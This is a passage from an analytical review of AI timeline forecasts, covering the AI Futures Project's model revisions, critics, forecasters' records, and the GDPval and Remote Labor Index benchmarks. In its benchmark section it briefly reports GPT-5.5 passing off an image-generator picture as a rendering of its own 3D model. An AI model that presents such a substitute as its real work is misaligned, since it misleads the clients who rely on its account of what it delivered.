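Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 is the closest thing to a threshold in the loss data. How long the loss takes to reach that range depends on what caused the break. The times in the table are measured from November 2026, at a loss of 0.76. The middle row uses the average pace since GPT-4, which is a reasonable guess if a backlog explains both the flat years and the sudden fall.

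| Annual fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (pace since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.04 (average since GPT-4) | 18 months | 24 months |
| 0.022 (pace before 2026) | 33 months | 44 months |

The first row gives spring 2027, in line with Pachocki's suggestion about AI research, and the last gives 2029 or 2030. None of these dates is an estimate for AGI, or even for an automated researcher, because nobody has shown that either requires a particular loss. The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that post-training alone could already turn current base models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, the date of that milestone hardly depends on how fast loss falls.

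The renewed gains weaken one argument for late AGI dates, that pretraining was exhausted and reinforcement learning would soon run out of room to grow. OpenAI's data contradict the claim about pretraining, so anyone who relied heavily on this argument should now expect somewhat earlier dates. The fall in loss does not justify multiplying the pace of the ECI or of time horizons by seven, because those measures already include whatever the better base models contributed to released products.

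The next few base models should help determine whether loss is falling because of a backlog or because research has sped up. If gw is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its spare compute and unused ideas, at a rate set by new chips and new research. If loss is still falling by about 0.156 a year in late 2027, and OpenAI's compute has grown no faster than usual, two years of delayed work will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

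## The AI Futures Project's changing dates and the record of other forecasters

Forecasters can get a date from a time horizon, a research speed-up or a falling loss only after deciding how it relates to a milestone. The AI Futures Project makes those decisions openly, in a computer model. It has published its dates and its reasons for changing them since its scenario AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Its forecasters moved their dates later over the following winter, then earlier three times in 2026. By November 2026 they thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

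### What the model forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) defines each milestone by what the AI could do if it were deployed in the present day. An Automated Coder (AC), using 5% of a leading AI company's computing power, would do as much coding as all the company's human coders could without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could do everything an AC can and would also replace the company's researchers. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to study, selecting experiments and learning from the results, would match that of the best researcher there. The group's older definition also required SARs to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as those researchers, so its earlier SAR dates refer to a harder milestone.

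Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is the milestone closest to AGI. The group describes it as able to automate all white-collar work. Formally, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group's model simulates software research, and the group calls the model's conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

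The December model predicts when an AC will arrive, starting from METR's time horizon. The forecaster estimates how the horizon grows with effective compute and chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as an AC, which gives the effective compute an AC would need. The model then simulates how soon a leading company reaches that amount through training compute, human labour and computation for experiments. As AI takes over more of the coding, software improves faster, which brings the date forward. The model repeats the simulation many times with different parameter values, and the spread of results becomes the timeline.

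After the AC, progress depends more on research taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, and the results help build a model with even better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating without more compute.

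The table follows two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Their dates include adjustments they make by hand to the model's output.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What mainly moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| Winter 2025–26 (AC) | late 2029 | early 2032 | Method |
| April 2026 (AC) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Data and parameters |
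| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | Method, slightly |
| November 2026 (SAR) | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | Data, from one report |

### Later dates in the winter of 2025

Even in April 2025, the team expected events to move slightly slower than in AI 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved back from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the article suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

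The milestone then was a superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and more numerous than human coders. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put it in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project accounts for the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
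| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of a year of the change came from slower progress than expected on METR's 80% horizon. Most of the rest came from better modelling, including the correction of two mistakes. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could code fully by itself.

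Lifland's own median moved by only about two years because he had already discounted the old model, which he suspected had unknown faults. That figure understates how far his view changed, since the AC is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

Kokotajlo's dates depended heavily on the time horizon doubling faster and faster. With a constant doubling time and his other parameters unchanged, his AC date would have been 2034, five years later than the one he gave. He thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning came to use most of the training compute, but the spring data showed progress speeding up.

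### April 2026: faster horizons and a lower bar

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters switched to METR's revised tasks and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an AC from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

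A simplified calculation separates the effects of his two changes. In it, the 80% horizon starts at one hour in February 2026, roughly that of Opus 4.6, and doubles at a constant rate. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | late 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | spring 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | autumn 2029 |

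The shorter doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months. Kokotajlo's published dates are earlier than these because his model also includes doublings that get faster over time and help from AI. The new doubling time is based on evidence, though some of it came from a change in METR's tasks. The lower bar is a judgement about what an AC would need, which no measurement of Opus 4.6 could settle.

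Someone could reasonably set the bar much lower. Cotra argues that few tasks inherently take a year, because people divide most large software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, AI agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. In the simplified calculation, lowering the bar from a year to 80 hours moves the AC's arrival from autumn 2029 to spring 2028.

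### August 2026: uplift and revenue

That bar is hard to choose, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one removes the work people could do without AI, so an uplift of 1 counts as no help.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at the AC, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months and gives May 2028.

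Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, which put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings in seven months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, which would have reached the same level about a year after Sonnet 4.5. Using that longer period gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

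The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. If staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but a rise in their enthusiasm between surveys would look like growth in uplift.

Here are the dates that other plausible inputs give:

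| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

The threshold matters less than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only four months. Today's uplift matters more, and nobody has measured it well. The values 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on developers' tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this method is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the true effect was probably larger. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell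 how long any one task took.

A reader of the August update also questioned the threshold, arguing that a large uplift does not show that a company could dismiss all its programmers, because AI may speed them up greatly yet achieve nothing without them. Suppose AI does 95% of coding tasks instantly and people have to do the rest. The uplift would be 20, but a company that fired its coders could not finish any project that needed the remaining 5%. In the full model, AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task, which removes the problem. That assumption is plausible, but the uplift trend does not show when it will come true.

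The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster can choose a revenue level that would correspond to an AC and convert it to an ECI score. For example, if the threshold were an invented $1 trillion, Anthropic, which was earning roughly $65 billion a year in September 2026, would need 18 more points, or 14 months at 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

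All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar AC dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He chose the parameters before calculating the dates, though the group concedes that its existing views may have influenced those choices. The methods also use the same model of how compute and software grow, so an error in that model would move all three dates together.

His final median was November 2027, and he gave a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. He had pushed his dates later in case the model contained unknown mistakes or training data ran short. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. The forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence, but their medians differed by more than two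 years and their 90% dates by four decades.

### November 2026: one report moves everyone

The November revision came from METR's report on Anthropic. If the company's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI was multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

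They tried several methods, most of them simple:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
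| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because most rest on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. A mistake about one company would therefore affect nearly all of them. METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.2 at the low end and by 2.1 at the high end, and a multiplier of 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the August model.

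The February date also relies on fewer than 4% of the futures that Kokotajlo's model simulated, because the rest didn't contain a speed-up as large as 1.7. Such a surprise could mean that an unlikely future had come about or that the model was wrong, and keeping only the matching simulations assumes the first. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. When they added the requirement that AI had multiplied the pace by only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the speed-up in those simulations was growing more slowly.

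Their earlier comparisons had found progress slower than in AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. Coding automation takes 1.75 years in AI 2027, from April 2025 to the start of 2027, so at 75% of that pace it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. But these percentages average measures as different as benchmark scores, revenue and compute. AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind, but on METR's November figures it was five months ahead of the scenario.

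### Simpler models and outside critics

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which objected above all to the original model's use of a curve on which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. titotal thought that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or fit existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and that this one did neither. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the criticism but argues that a flawed model can still be useful. The forecasters conceded a few mistakes and rejected most of the criticisms in their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Their December revision then moved the model's date by up to five years, which supports titotal's doubts about the original, although the data since have favoured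 early dates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa from February, avoids the disputed curve altogether. Kwa uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and leaves out time horizons. Two equations do most of the work:

growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute, so C × S is effective compute. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the model divides their labour by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute.

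Suppose 1/v is 3, within Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. Multiplying effective compute by e^3, or about 20, then raises automation from 50% to 73%. Three more increases of the same size raise it to 88%, 95% and 98%. Kwa estimated that automation was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. From the middle of that range, reaching 99% takes 5.1 such increases. If software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and each increase takes 14 months. Automation would then reach 99% in six years, at the start of 2032. The full model also has a median of 2032, though it lets automation speed up research, makes software harder to improve and slows the growth of compute after 2029.

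Much of the gap between that date and the AI Futures Project's much earlier one comes from using different milestones. In the same calculation, automation reaches 95% in early 2030, close to Lifland's August median of January 2030 for the AC. At 95%, people do a twentieth of the work, which corresponds to Kokotajlo's uplift of 20. The match is approximate because Kwa counts all AI research tasks, while the AC covers only coding.

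Kwa's model is deliberately cautious. It assumes that AI never automates every task, and it gives research taste no separate role. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The results depend most on the parameters β and v, whose values are educated guesses. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work. He doubts that anyone could test the model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then.

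The November update drew a different kind of criticism from Tadepalli (2026), who points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns AI research and not the step from a SAR to a TED-AI. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but they doubt that automated researchers could quickly get the data needed to master other kinds of work. METR's findings at Anthropic shouldn't change their minds about that.

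Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. Calculations that credit AI with most of Anthropic's speed-up assume that it makes researchers about seven times as fast. In the model Tadepalli uses, a company with that uplift would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The 98% fits a rule that having N times as many researchers is worth the same as making each one √N times as fast. Under that rule, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many researchers, so the company could match its output without AI by keeping one researcher in 49, or about 2%, with it. By the same rule, the 40% of headcount that OpenAI's median researcher would give up implies that researchers work only 1.3 times as fast (√(1/0.6)), which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%.

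That comparison probably understates how useful AI is. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher, but not much higher. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November shift was people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before.

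### How forecasters have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, reviewed 18 months of them in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

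Todd had made some of the forecasts himself, as a member of LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
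| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median was wrong by about 28 years. Todd also forecast this badly, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

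Todd gives two reasons for his errors in forecasting benchmark scores. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also thought of low scores as rising by a fixed amount each year, when their growth was closer to exponential. A score of 2% that gains two points a year reaches 10% after four years, but one that doubles every year reaches 32%.

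Cotra gave up her January forecast within two months, citing both METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and the model's results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Forecasters have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of that year, but the result was 81%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that OpenAI's valuation had grown more slowly than AI 2027 predicted, although its revenue had grown slightly faster. A review at the end of 2025 would have been much less one-sided than Todd's.

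The misses in Todd's table are not independent either. Anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have guessed too low on nearly every benchmark, so many of the errors may come from a single mistake. Likewise, someone who always expects fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast. Distinguishing skill from a general tendency to expect fast or slow progress would require forecasts from both fast and slow periods, including 2025, when several coding predictions proved too high.

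### Whether skill at benchmarks carries over to AGI

Forecasting benchmark scores and forecasting AGI both require a view of how quickly compute and algorithms will improve. Todd's results are good evidence against late AGI dates that relied on slow progress in mathematics and coding. People who held those dates should now expect AGI sooner, unless they have another reason for a late date.

Two people can make the same forecast for every benchmark and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose both predicted that models would score 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026. One expects AGI in 2028 because she thinks AI will soon automate research and then learn everything else. The other expects it in 2040 because he thinks most jobs require skills that nobody knows how to test or train. A score of 94% would fit both views equally well. A result could favor one date over the other only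 if the two had predicted different things, for instance about how much office work AI would take over in 2027.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though models improved faster on benchmarks than most of them had predicted. Companies may need time to adopt the technology, or benchmark gains may be worth less in ordinary work than they seem. Anyone forecasting AGI, rather than only benchmark scores, has to choose between these explanations.

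Kokotajlo's own record shows that skill at forecasting technology doesn't always carry over to politics. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that anticipated chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical forecasts mostly held up and its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. AI propaganda was less effective than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extending a trend line doesn't help to predict politics. The AI Futures Project's forecasters assume that nobody slows development down, so predicting when AGI will actually arrive also requires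 a political forecast.

The group's technical forecasts also seem to have missed a development close to the milestone itself. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path through the April 2025 model. But the later model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that the group now believes happened. If METR's estimate is right, the group predicted a coding benchmark well but was badly surprised by how much AI would help research, and its dates for a SAR depend on that help.

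Forecasts of uplift would test that skill more directly, and they can be checked soon. On Kokotajlo's August figures, coding uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. Checking this would require a better measure than staff surveys, because staff could report the same numbers if they overestimated uplift more as their enthusiasm grew.

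## Tests built from paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics and programming, but high scores on those are weak evidence about whether AI can do the work of an insurance clerk or a video editor. In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks based on paid work. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat human experts nearly half the time. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. A reader could have concluded from GDPval alone that office work was close to automation, or from the RLI alone that automation had hardly begun.

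### How each test samples work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they are the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

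Other experts in the same occupation see the request and rank at least two unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The launch scores cover 220 of the tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each model. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models overused em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name in its work.

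For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished jobs, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 of the 550 they received. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost an average of $633, with a median of $200. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

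For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI passes only if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "a reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although agreement is easier when almost everything fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex.

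### Scores since launch

| Date | GDPval, wins and ties | RLI, projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | – |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and the April score comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The July score is the highest on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard.

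OpenAI has since changed how it reports GDPval. The results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) come from a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which rates models against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Brand and Burnham explain that this version includes no human work, so its ratings can't show how often a model matches an expert. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, although its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and its president considered Astra AGI.

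Artificial Analysis also uses an AI judge in place of human graders, which can inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did.

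The RLI score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, or from 6 projects to 38. With so few projects, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5. The test conditions also improved. At launch, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models. Much of the increase still probably came from better models, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even with more time and software than agents had at launch.

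### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 set a GDPval record of 84.9% but completed only 6.3% of RLI projects. Much of the gap is explained by the kinds of file each benchmark requires. More than half of GDPval's tasks are research, and the results are typically documents, spreadsheets or slides. The RLI consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, partly because it excludes jobs that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as server software. Models are weaker at audio and visual work, and often fail to detect when they have done it badly.

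At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or empty files in 18%. In one typical failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and received eight seconds. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It also submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and code for interactive charts.

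The two tests also score near misses differently. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, so a report with a mistake can win if the expert's report is duller or has a worse mistake. On the RLI, an otherwise excellent set of drawings fails if the client could not use it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators judge which of two AIs came closer to finishing a project. By that measure, newer models did steadily better, though nearly all their projects still failed.

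Differences in context explain less of the gap between the two tests, since both give the AI everything it needs and nothing irrelevant, as Brand and Burnham point out. Context matters more for the gap between either test and an ordinary job, where an employee often has to work out what a request means and find the right files first. GDPval scores fell when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context.

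The RLI also requires a whole project, whereas GDPval often requires one document. If a project has ten steps that must all be right, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the project about 11% of the time (0.8^10 = 0.107), assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A test that scored the steps separately would give the AI 80%. Raising the success rate per step to 90% raises the rate for the project to 35%, and 95% raises it to 60%.

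Progress on single tasks does seem to be gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous gains and little evidence of abrupt jumps. Gradual gains like these are compatible with the RLI's sixfold rise in under a year if many projects had been failing because of one or two steps.

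But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If errors simply accumulated at a constant rate per hour of work, an AI that completes 15.8% of projects lasting 11.5 hours would complete about 62% of three-hour projects and almost none lasting 46 hours. Compounding errors of this kind therefore can't be the main explanation. Models fail at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A project's difficulty for an AI seems to depend more on whether it includes a kind of step the AI can't do than on how long the project would take a person.

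This is also a reason to be cautious about METR's time horizons. Fable 5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index converts to a horizon of at least 20 hours. On METR's curve, with the slope used earlier, a model with that horizon would complete about 60% of tasks of the RLI's median length, nearly four times Fable 5's actual rate on the RLI.

### What has happened to paid work

Spending on AI has grown far faster than its visible effects on employment. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is about 3% of what Americans earn in GDPval's 44 occupations, although the revenue comes from all over the world and much of it pays for help with work that people still do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

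The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so this was about 1% of the total for those six months. The count could be too high, because companies might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that stop replacing people who leave.

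Effects should show up sooner among freelancers, because a client who no longer needs one can stop posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. This may be because clients now see less difference between an expert and a cheaper freelancer with AI.

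Counts of job postings show larger falls. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says that postings on Upwork fell in 2025 by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. AI may not have caused all of this, since clients also post fewer jobs when business is slow. Some demand has also moved to generative AI and creative production, where contracts grew 90% in a year, though average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

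In early 2026, Upwork's managers said AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The median RLI project cost $200, yet the best agent could then complete only about 4% of RLI projects. Part of the explanation is that small writing and translation jobs are much easier for AI than the RLI's multimedia projects. But a client who would once have paid $200 for professional work may also settle for something worse that costs almost nothing. Such work counts as a failure on the RLI, but the freelancer still loses the job. Demand for professionals can therefore fall even while AI scores low on a test of professional quality.

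Effects on measured productivity are harder to find, and no large effect on total economic output has appeared yet. This is only weak evidence against AI's usefulness. If AI saved a tenth of the working time in GDPval's 44 occupations, that would be worth about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US GDP. Spread over three years, the gain would add about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which can easily vary by more than that for other reasons. Official figures also miss benefits that people don't pay for. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, Americans were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

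### Slow adoption for reasons other than ability

Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers all took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Comparing AI companies with other firms gives a rough idea of how much such barriers slow the use of AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. Law firms can buy Codex too, but they may have confidential files that it isn't allowed to read, or nobody to set it up. Some of the difference could also be due to more capable models, if OpenAI's staff use ones that the public can't.

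Better models seem to attract more use, but the link is weak. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5.6's GDPval gains in the work of 19 business departments with how quickly those departments turned to the company's strongest models. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so GDPval gains account for only about 12% of the variation in that speed. With 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are also consistent with no link.

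Price can also delay adoption. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every RLI project and completed 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $950, more than the average project's original cost of $633. The client would also have to check every attempt to find the successful ones. Falling prices would soon change this calculation, even if the model never improved.

### What a saturated test would show

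Brand and Burnham expect that even AI that scored perfectly on these tests would change jobs without eliminating them. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

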